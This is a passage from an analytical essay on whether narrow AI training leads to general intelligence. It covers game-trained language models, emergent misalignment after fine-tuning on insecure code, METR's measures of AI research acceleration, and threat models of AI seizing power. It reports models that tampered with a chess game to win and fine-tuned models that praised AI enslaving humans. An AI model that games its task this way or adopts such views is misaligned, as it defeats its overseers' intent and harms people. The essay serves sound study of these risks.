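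The blog post goes further and argues that if a language model doesn't excel at chess, the reason must be that it works by predicting the next piece of text. According to the post, the model ought to excel because chess is a small, closed world and the training data contains an enormous amount of it.

An older experiment counts strongly against this explanation. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same type as Google's Gemini models, though much smaller, only on text about games. The text covered chess, Connect Four, Hex and Chess960, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. A typical training example gave a board, a move and the resulting board, then listed legal moves with an estimate of how likely each was to win. For chess, those estimates came from Stockfish.

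The trained network predicted text like a language model, but it tracked the board reliably and made good, legal moves in all four games. The researchers then combined it with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses. The network itself worked out the position after each move, so the search didn't need a separate program that knew the rules. This system reached grandmaster level in chess while considering about 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, whereas traditional engines may consider millions. In another version, the researchers trained the network to write out the search as text, including the moves it considered and their values, before choosing a move.

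So a network trained to predict text can play excellent chess if it has the right training data. However, this network could play only four games, and it learned to imitate judgements supplied by engines. General-purpose models are trained on a much broader range of text, including a great deal about chess, but most of that writing comments on games and doesn't give the whole board position after every move.

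Queen, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2026, combines a small language model with a network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine's network processes the position, and the language model turns its output into a move with a written explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives Queen's rating as 2697, which is grandmaster strength. The engine's network has a rating of 2987 by itself. Without that network, the language model has a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games.

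Nearly all of Queen's chess skill therefore comes from the narrow part. Its language model is far smaller than the leading ones, so the low rating is weak evidence about how well they play. Queen still gives users both strong moves and clear explanations, and a general-purpose model that can call on a chess engine has the same advantage.

### Language models that write players

A model that can write a game engine may not need an existing one. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, the source of the search rules that worked with separately trained networks, describes a system in which language models write a program that chooses every move.

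The code has two parts. One is a search procedure that must work unchanged in every game. It determines which lines of play the program explores and how it combines the results. The other is knowledge about a single game, such as a way to estimate who is winning, which a language model writes from the rules. The system repeatedly picks a promising program, has a language model propose changes to the code, and runs matches to test whether they help. In games with hidden information, such as poker, it also checks that the program doesn't use the opponent's hidden cards. Once the programs reliably beat their current opponent, the best of them becomes the next opponent.

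To compare search procedures across games with very different scoring, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each one achieved over a standard search:

(new result − standard result) ÷ (best possible result − standard result)

Suppose the standard search averages 0.2 points in a game where the best possible result is 1, and a new search averages 0.6 with the same knowledge of the game. The new search scores (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, which means it has closed half the gap between the standard search and a perfect result. The score does not mean that it won half its games.

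The researchers developed the programs on 50 games and tested them on more than 400 games and game-like environments, some of them computer-generated. Their opponents were 15 established versions of Monte Carlo tree search with the same computing budget. The search procedure that the researchers examined most closely ranked first in all four groups of tests. They had picked it because it was the most consistent of several, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the others also did well. This ranking compares general methods with each other, so we can't infer how the programs would do against a specialist like Stockfish.

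Writing a program that plays a game does not make its author able to play in the ordinary sense. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov themselves. Chollet's account of intelligence, however, credits a program's skill to the process that produced it. Here, that process includes a language model, many automated matches and a framework that people designed, so the language model deserves only part of the credit.

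The result matters more than the question of credit when judging what AI systems can do. Bundy's "Big Switch", which sends each task to the right narrow system, can only choose among systems that already exist, whereas this system produces a new one from the rules of a game. But like self-play, this method needs a clear score and trials that take few resources. Both are common in computing and engineering but rare in politics.

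Models that can write and run programs can also act outside the game. In a 2025 study, researchers asked language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of the models interfered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. The researchers had told them to win, so the result isn't evidence that the models had goals of their own, but it supports Omohundro's warning that even the goal of winning at chess can lead a machine to use means nobody intended.

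## Experiments in which narrow training changed a model broadly

In several recent experiments, researchers gave a general-purpose model further training on one small task, such as noughts and crosses or writing faulty code, and its answers on unrelated subjects changed too. In some cases the model became better at mathematics, and in others it began to give harmful answers. A chess engine that trains on more chess, by contrast, only gets better at chess.

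Researchers call this further training fine-tuning. Many of these experiments start from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to answer questions.

### Games that improved mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play three games against themselves: noughts and crosses, three-card Kuhn poker, and a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently. Each model wrote out its reasoning before every move and learned only from the final result, scored as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

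Going first is an advantage in noughts and crosses, so a win from that seat is weaker evidence of good play. The training therefore used this signal:

result − recent average result for that game and seat

If first players have recently averaged 0.4, a win by the first player counts as 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Second players then average −0.4, so a win by the second player counts as 1.4. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and its test scores fell.

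The team tested the models on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics and the others in science and general knowledge. As a control, they trained copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. These are the average scores, in per cent:

| Model | Before | After self-play | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 | 46.1 |
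| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, accounting for nearly all of the gain. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not help, and playing against a fixed opponent helped only until the model learned to exploit it.

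Liu and colleagues think that the models learned habits of reasoning by playing the games, and that these habits also help in mathematics. Late in training, the models worked through a problem case by case in 72% of game records and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of game records but only 28% of mathematics solutions. These figures show that the models used the same habits in games and mathematics, but not that they learned them from the games.

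Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, kept the three games but changed the reward. A player can win at poker with a rule of thumb like "kings usually win, so bet", which is no help in algebra. The team therefore had GPT-4 rate samples of play for how well the reasoning would transfer to other subjects (from 0 to 1) and how well it developed from turn to turn (from −1 to 1). The training signal became:

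(game signal × transferability) + 0.2 × development

Across the same eight benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 33.1% to 43.3%, and its score on a programming test rose from 68% to 78%. Some of the gains are small in absolute terms. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the model doubled its score by solving six problems instead of three. The gains also didn't come from games alone, because GPT-4 had instructions to look for reasoning useful in mathematics and coding.

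Training on the arcade game Snake had a more uneven effect. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, to pick the best and worst moves for a snake racing another snake to apples. Its average mathematics score rose only from 47.7% to 49.4%, but its score rose from 44.8% to 55.0% in geometry and from 54.9% to 82.6% on arithmetic questions about pictures of simple objects.

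Two controls show that both the reward and the training method mattered. When the researchers rewarded random moves, the average across these three areas barely changed. When they trained the model to imitate correct answers instead of using reinforcement learning, its mathematics score fell to 38.0%. However, the game's instructions included mathematical hints, such as advice to calculate the distance to each apple. Without the hints, the gain in mathematics shrank from 1.7 points to 0.3, although the model still reached 80.4% on the picture questions.

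The broadest of these experiments used 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text characters. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on all of them in *GlyphBench* and tested it on 3,100 reasoning problems. Its accuracy rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. A copy trained on 100 mathematics problems reached 62.3%, and one trained on 100 programming problems reached 59.0%. The lead over mathematics training is small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.0 points. It may not extend to many other kinds of task, since the reasoning problems included some games, and separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair were inconclusive.

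### New abilities or old ones?

If a model improves at mathematics after playing poker, it may already have been able to solve the problems and only have learned to solve them more reliably, for instance by reasoning for longer or finishing its answers properly. Several results favour this explanation over the alternative that poker taught it something new.

Three teams tested the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same 500 mathematics problems before any game training, and their scores varied widely. The model scored 73.4% for Liu and colleagues, 65.8% for Feng and colleagues, and 56.4% in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). These differences must come from how the teams ran the test, and they are larger than most of the gains from game training. After three different kinds of game training, the scores were much closer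 together, at 78.2%, 76.0% and 74.0%. We would expect this if the training mainly helped the model use abilities it already had.

The size of the SPIRAL effect is also uncertain. When Feng and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the average score on the eight benchmarks rose by about 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in the original study. On one competition test, the trained model solved about two fewer problems out of 40 than the base model.

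Molfetta and colleagues provide the best evidence on what the gains depend on. They trained MuZero-like engines on four board games, including Connect 4 and a simplified Othello. They then turned the engines' searches into text that explained the chosen move, an alternative and the likely replies, and used this text to train language models. As a control, they used games played by a program that followed simple fixed rules. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent:

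| Model | Before | Trained on engine searches | Trained on the simple program's games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 36.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning on | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.2 | 19.3 |

For the smallest model, the simple program produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points, so expert play accounts for little of the gain. The two middle rows show the same model. Turning on extended reasoning, which requires no training, raised its score by more than 26 points, and the games then added almost nothing.

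Llama had the lowest scores of all, yet it gained nothing here and only 2 points from SPIRAL, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain the small gains in some models. A model's gains from a game seem to depend on what it learned in earlier training.

This explanation also fits the large improvement on picture questions after training on Snake. Another team had trained the same Qwen model on mathematics instead, and it scored 79.3%, close to the 82.6% it scored after Snake. Training as different as Snake and mathematics probably did not teach the model the same new skill.

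The models trained by Molfetta and colleagues generally also got better at board games they had not practised, and some of that improvement may be new skill. But the experiments give little support to the idea that training on a narrow game can build mathematical ability from scratch.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Narrow training can also change how a model tends to behave. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw, with no warning to the user.

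After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give alarming answers to harmless questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, dangerous advice and praise for Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, broadly meaning harmful or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

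The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The rate also depends on the model. On the selected questions, it reached about 50% for GPT-4.1 but was almost zero for some weaker models.

Betley and colleagues compared the model with three others:

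- One learned from secure code in the same format.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the users in the examples asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.

None of them became broadly misaligned in the same way. The teaching examples are the most informative because the code was identical and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed. The researchers concluded that the model responds to the intent behind the answers. Secretly giving a beginner dangerous code suggests malice, but supplying it for a lesson does not.

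Training data other than insecure code can also trigger the effect. The team produced a weaker form of it by training on lists of numbers that often included 666 and 911. It appeared mostly when the test questions resembled the training format. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, including in models with as few as half a billion weights.

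In a later test, Nadaf did not find the protective effect of the teaching context. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both versions of the code, and the model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on the insecure version and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching version. He did find the expected difference in the first training step, where the insecure version pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers. The effect of apparent intent is therefore well supported in GPT-4o but may not be visible in the behaviour of smaller models.

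### A persona already in the model

A model that learns from a huge range of human writing has to predict what careful doctors, swindlers and fanatics would each write, so it may have something like a set of characters, or personas, that it can adopt. On this explanation, training on bad code makes one careless or malicious persona more active, rather than teaching the model thousands of separate bad answers, and the model then answers every question as that persona.

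Nadaf looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. As the model processes each piece of text, it passes a list of 5,120 numbers from layer to layer. He gave the model each response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the numbers had to come from the description. He summarised these differences as a few directions in the space of possible lists. The directions from four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

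Nadaf could then remove the persona or add it. If h is the list of numbers and u is a direction of length 1, the two operations are:

- Removing: replace h with h − (h · u)u
- Adding: replace h with h + a·u, where a is the dose

The product h · u measures how far the list points along that direction. Removing the direction sets this product to zero and leaves everything else unchanged, like deleting the height from a position on a map.

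A model fine-tuned on bad advice in one subject gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona directions throughout the fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. He then added the persona to the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning. As he added more of it, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 45.4%, while adding a random direction had no effect.

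Adding the persona showed that the model could already behave this way and did not need to learn how from the bad advice. The result of removing it is harder to interpret, because this also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Removal may have left the model unable to represent a reckless adviser. The random directions may also have been a weak comparison, since the model probably uses them less. Removing the persona after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers, so either other parts of the model contribute or the late removal was less effective.

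*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) discusses two other explanations. Fine-tuning might erase some of a model's earlier safety training, much as learning one game can erase how to play another. Or it might be easier for training to make a model bad in general than bad in only one subject.

Some of their own results fit the idea of forgetting. When they fine-tuned a model on real answers from a chemistry forum, even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular ones caused more. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had no such safety training to forget. They had to present the questions inside a programming task because the model answered everything with code, and some answers, such as a program that displayed the message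 "join my cult", were hard to classify.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning predicted 20–50% of the variation across questions in how harmful its answers were afterward. So the harmfulness of the answers depends partly on the model's earlier state, whichever explanation is right.

### Why more chess does not do this to a chess network

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing network, so its side effects depend on what the network has already learned. AlphaZero's chess network learned only from chess. Training it to lose on purpose would make it play terrible chess, but could not make it give bad medical advice, because it has no representation of medicine, advice or malicious people and can only output chess moves.

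In the experiment by Molfetta and colleagues, engines learned to play board games well but learned no mathematics. Training a language model on text based on the same engines' searches then raised its mathematics score by half. Because the games were the same, the difference must lie in what the language model had learned from its earlier and much broader training. The lack of such training probably also explains the poor transfer between game engines.

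### Step 2 and the source of new desires

These results count against the idea that an AI system gains one skill at a time and otherwise stays the same, which is what makes step 2 seem obvious. They do not refute step 2 itself, the claim that no plausible route leads to general intelligence. In these experiments the narrow task mostly brought out abilities the models already had, and it did little for models that already reasoned well. A defender of step 2 can fairly say that nobody has shown a narrow game making a model more general than its earlier training allowed. But then the important part of the route is that earlier, broad training, and the defender has to argue that it will not lead to general intelligence.

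The misalignment experiments show that developers can't assume a narrow training task will have only narrow effects. A company that fine-tunes a model to write code may also change how it answers questions about politics or medicine, and tests of the model's code would not reveal this.

Emergent misalignment is consistent with Jebari and Lundborg's view that an agent can get a fundamentally new desire only from an outside source, because fine-tuning and the original training on human text are both outside sources. But the experiments show that the people doing the training need not intend the result or include it in their examples. Nobody gave GPT-4o examples that praised the enslavement of humans. This makes it look less safe to assume, as Jebari and Lundborg did, that developers are unlikely to create a general agent by mistake.

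Even so, a model that says AIs should rule does not necessarily want to rule. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal. Hostile answers to a few questions don't show that the model has a desire in Jebari and Lundborg's sense. To test for such a desire, researchers would have to give the model real choices over many steps and see whether it consistently worked towards power.

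## How general-purpose systems were built and what they can do in use

Developers built general-purpose models by training networks to predict text on nearly every subject, then rewarding them for correct answers, and later giving them tools and long tasks. They borrowed methods from game-playing research, but nobody made a general-purpose model by extending a chess engine.

### Predicting text

Early in training, the network reads part of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.) The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

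−log p(the word that actually comes next)

If the passage is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3, the negative natural logarithm of that probability. At 90% the error would be 0.1, so training to reduce the error pushes the probability up. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. Learning grammar reduces the total error, and so does learning geography. A network that can do arithmetic will predict the last line of a worked sum much more accurately than one that can't.

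AlphaZero's training minimizes almost the same expression, with moves in place of words. AlphaZero got its targets from its own search, so it could learn only in domains where a program could work out the result of each move. A language model gets its targets from text people have written, which covers many subjects, including law, cookery and chess. The transformer, the network design behind today's models, also came from outside game research. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, the field in which Bar-Hillel had diagnosed the first-step fallacy.

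### Rewarding correct answers

A network that only predicts text will reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge, because the text contains both. Developers therefore train it further by reinforcement learning, with some of the reward based on which answers people prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer instead.

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice, so its average reward is 0.25. A common version of the method subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, so a correct attempt counts as 0.75 and a wrong one as −0.25. The algorithm then makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. The SPIRAL experiments used the same kind of correction for noughts and crosses.

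This part of the process draws the most on earlier work with games, since AlphaZero also learned by trying moves and strengthening whatever led to a win. But AlphaZero could begin with random moves, because even when both players move at random, one of them sometimes wins. A network that wrote random symbols would almost never produce a correct proof, so the algorithm would have nothing to reward. Because the network has already been trained on text, some of its first attempts succeed.

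The method also needs a clear score, as it did with games. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on other kinds of task might not have sped up in the same way. It found no speed-up on another measure, which gives models no external tools, but had too little data to be sure.

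### Tools and long tasks

A language model produces only text, but other software can treat some of that text as commands. The software runs a command, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. In this way, the model can search the web, edit files, or run a program and fix errors in the code, sometimes over hundreds of steps.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of tasks that general-purpose AI systems can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks at which the model has a 50% success rate. They first timed experts on the tasks. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, its horizon is two hours, however quickly the model itself works. Newsroom America reports that the time horizon of the leading models doubles every four months,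 which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. That is very fast, but few employers would accept a 50% failure rate.

METR updated these results in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR had the models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

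### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics has a clear score, and the models' record there is extraordinary. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which starts out as a simple sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Bernhard Riemann extended this function to the complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood cases, the real part of s is exactly 1/2 wherever the function equals zero. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, because the function encodes the prime numbers, the hypothesis sets the tightest possible limit on how much the number of primes below a given size can differ from the predicted number.

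On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified the proof the next day in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and several independently written checking programs accepted the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, where an independent checker went through the 1.48 million declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors.

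According to Maier, Alpöge wrote in his note that he discovered the proof while working with Claude. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can do with a strong mathematician, but it doesn't show how far Claude would have got alone.

People also don't yet understand the proof very well. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft that explains it in ordinary mathematical language, but the draft relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The Lean code does prove everything, so this gap does not cast doubt on the theorem.

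People also use Claude for programming, writing and much else, so it is not a specialised theorem prover. It is now very hard to maintain that models trained on text can only repeat what people have already written. The proof is weaker evidence about work that can't be checked automatically, because Lean, like a game, has fixed rules and a program can check at once whether a step is legal.

### Can models do AI research?

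A model that helps researchers build better models could bring general intelligence sooner, whatever obstacles remain. AI research is therefore more directly relevant to step 2 than mathematics is.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. They set eight new problems of the sort AI developers work on, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model being tested only described experiments. A separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single processor, so the test did not reward programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and paid them to read up on the relevant field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best of their attempts set the standard.

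The main score is a ratio:

computing time the expert needed to reach a result ÷ computing time the model needed to reach it

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it very probably beat the experts, but perhaps not by much. Each run cost $282, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for an expert, which included the expert's pay. The leading models' score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Jaffe and Sherburn found no acceleration when they ignored computing time and compared only the final results.

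They also looked for originality in 540 solutions that models had submitted and about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs, and found no component that was new to the literature. The models had tuned, combined or modified known techniques. None of the human solutions contained an invention either, which makes the finding less damning.

The experts had one clear advantage in that the best of them measured how much a result varied by chance and disregarded any smaller improvement, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. The problems were also tidier than most real research, since the models could see their scores as they worked and nobody asked them to decide which problems were worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the scores of two models fell by half or slightly more, although four problems are too few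 to be certain.

Models can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, yet they invent nothing in experiments on AI. One possible reason is that mistakes are easier to detect in proofs. Lean, a proof checker, rejects a bad step almost at once, whereas a researcher may have to pay for a whole experiment to test a bad idea for a training method, and the result can still be ambiguous.

### Acceleration at Anthropic

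Models might speed up research by doing its routine parts, even without inventing much. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, investigating whether this was happening. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR took no payment for the work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

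Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and is based largely on an index that combines many benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

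There are reasons for caution. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at the released models could argue that there was one sudden jump and otherwise no change of pace.

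If the figure is right, the effect on individual researchers must be much larger than a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in stages. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more computing power for training:

growth in capability = growth from better methods + growth from more computing power

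Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute 0.5 to a total growth of 1. If total growth doubles to 2 and computing power still contributes 0.5, better methods must now contribute 1.5, three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two-thirds at the start, they would need to contribute 2.5 times as much.

Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. To triple that rate without more computing power, researchers would need to get nine times as much done. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the speed-up in labour at four to nine times, and raises it to perhaps ten because the easiest ideas run out faster. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve.

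This result depends heavily on the square root. If labour mattered somewhat more than computing power, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery would take about five times the labour rather than nine. Either figure would mean a large change in how people do research, but not that the models do it alone. In June, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

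In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Failures on easy questions

The same models still get simple things wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

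On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the models averaged 86%. Independent errors would produce a gap of about this size. A model that is right 97% of the time would get four questions in a row right about 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and a hundred in a row only about 5% of the time. Even a low error rate therefore matters in long tasks, although an agent can correct the mistakes it notices.

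Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the error rates on everyday easy questions are probably lower. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar weakness. Every model in that test failed on 62% of the counting items, and GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, trailed a rival at perceiving colour.

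A person who could help prove the Riemann hypothesis could certainly count mugs, but we can't assume the same of a machine. Bundy warned that inferring one ability from another leads us to trust machines too much. It can also lead us to trust them too little, if we see a machine miscount mugs and conclude that its mathematics must be fake.

### A narrow system on the road

Waymo's driverless cars show what a narrow system can achieve in use. Like Boss in 2007, they only drive, but they carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo's published analyses, which by late 2025 covered more than 100 million driverless miles, found roughly 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance. The company did the analysis itself, but the distance is long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

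The cars have still made some strange mistakes. In May 2025 Waymo announced a recall of the cars' software because some had hit gates and chains across roadways. Later that year, several drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, and in December the company recalled the software again to fix this.

Most human drivers know to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. These failures fit Bundy's warning about machines that are too dumb, and that part of the 2017 argument still holds. But a narrow system is easier to judge and restrain. We can compare Waymo's crashes per mile with those of human drivers, and a regulator can take the cars off the road with one order. General-purpose models have no single measure like that, because users keep finding new uses for them.

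### Route or dead end?

Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose models are on the way to general intelligence. In 2023 LeCun wrote, "On the road to AGI, Large Language Models are an off-ramp." Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, quoted this remark and set out a fuller case in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), where he argued that improving language models step by step was not a practical way to reach human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing power.

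Goertzel called the models "closed-scope", meaning that they handle only tasks that the internet contains examples of. The models look general because those tasks are far more varied than any one person's, but they are limited to what people knew when developers collected the data. Humans go beyond what they know, which is why the internet is full of tasks that nobody could have done a century ago.

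This objection is better than the complaint that AI masters one domain at a time, because it explains how a system can be very broad and still lack something. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Claude could not have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis from the internet, which contained none. The proof is also hard to reconcile with one of the weaknesses Goertzel listed, a limited capacity for complex multi-step reasoning. Goertzel could answer that proving theorems is a familiar kind of task even when the theorem is new. Jaffe and Sherburn found no inventions in the models' solutions, which fits the objection better, although the human solutions contained none either.

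Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say but don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly addresses this, since a model's own successes and failures then change its weights. But the weights generally stop changing once a company releases the model, so it doesn't keep learning from its work as an employee would.

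By contrast, Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, described chatbots as "the emergence of human-like intelligence". They think the greatest human achievements needed language together with invention, complex inference, a body and self-awareness, and that chatbots now lack only the last two. They therefore disagree with Goertzel about invention, the ability for which the evidence from AI research is least favorable to the models. Whether a machine needs a body or self-awareness depends on the task, and the mathematics required neither.

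Reactions to METR's work in November 2026 were divided in the same way. Mowshowitz saw no clear bottleneck between current systems and ones that improve themselves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that researchers needed to do much more work to understand why. These positions are compatible for now, because METR measured the acceleration mainly on well-specified tasks.

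If language models stall short of general intelligence, as the sceptics expect, that would still not establish step 2, which denies that there is any plausible route. LeCun and Goertzel both reject the language-model route because they believe they know a better one. LeCun left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025 to found a company that builds systems of a different design, and Goertzel thought that language models could form a significant part of a larger system with human-level abilities.

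## Cases: what taking political power would require

Step 3 of the argument from narrow AI is that seeking and taking political power requires general intelligence. If that is true, we can judge how near the danger is by how near general intelligence is. Otherwise, a system could be dangerous while still failing at simple tasks such as counting coffee mugs.

In his essay criticising the argument from common sense, Häggström asked which abilities a machine would need to take power from people. He thought building better AI was probably one of them. AlphaZero did not worry him much, because skill at board games is probably a minor part of intelligence. Language worried him more, because people control so much of the world by talking and writing, as when a president moves an army by signing a document.

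### Power without general intelligence

Häggström also welcomed the term "prepotent AI", which Critch and Krueger had introduced in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. An AI system is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if people could not then stop or reverse the change even if they all wanted to. Nothing in this definition requires general intelligence. Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each be enough:

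- Technological autonomy is the ability to do new science and engineering better than all the world's top experts together.
- Replication speed is the ability to make copies and use up physical resources before people can intervene.
- Social acumen is the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources.

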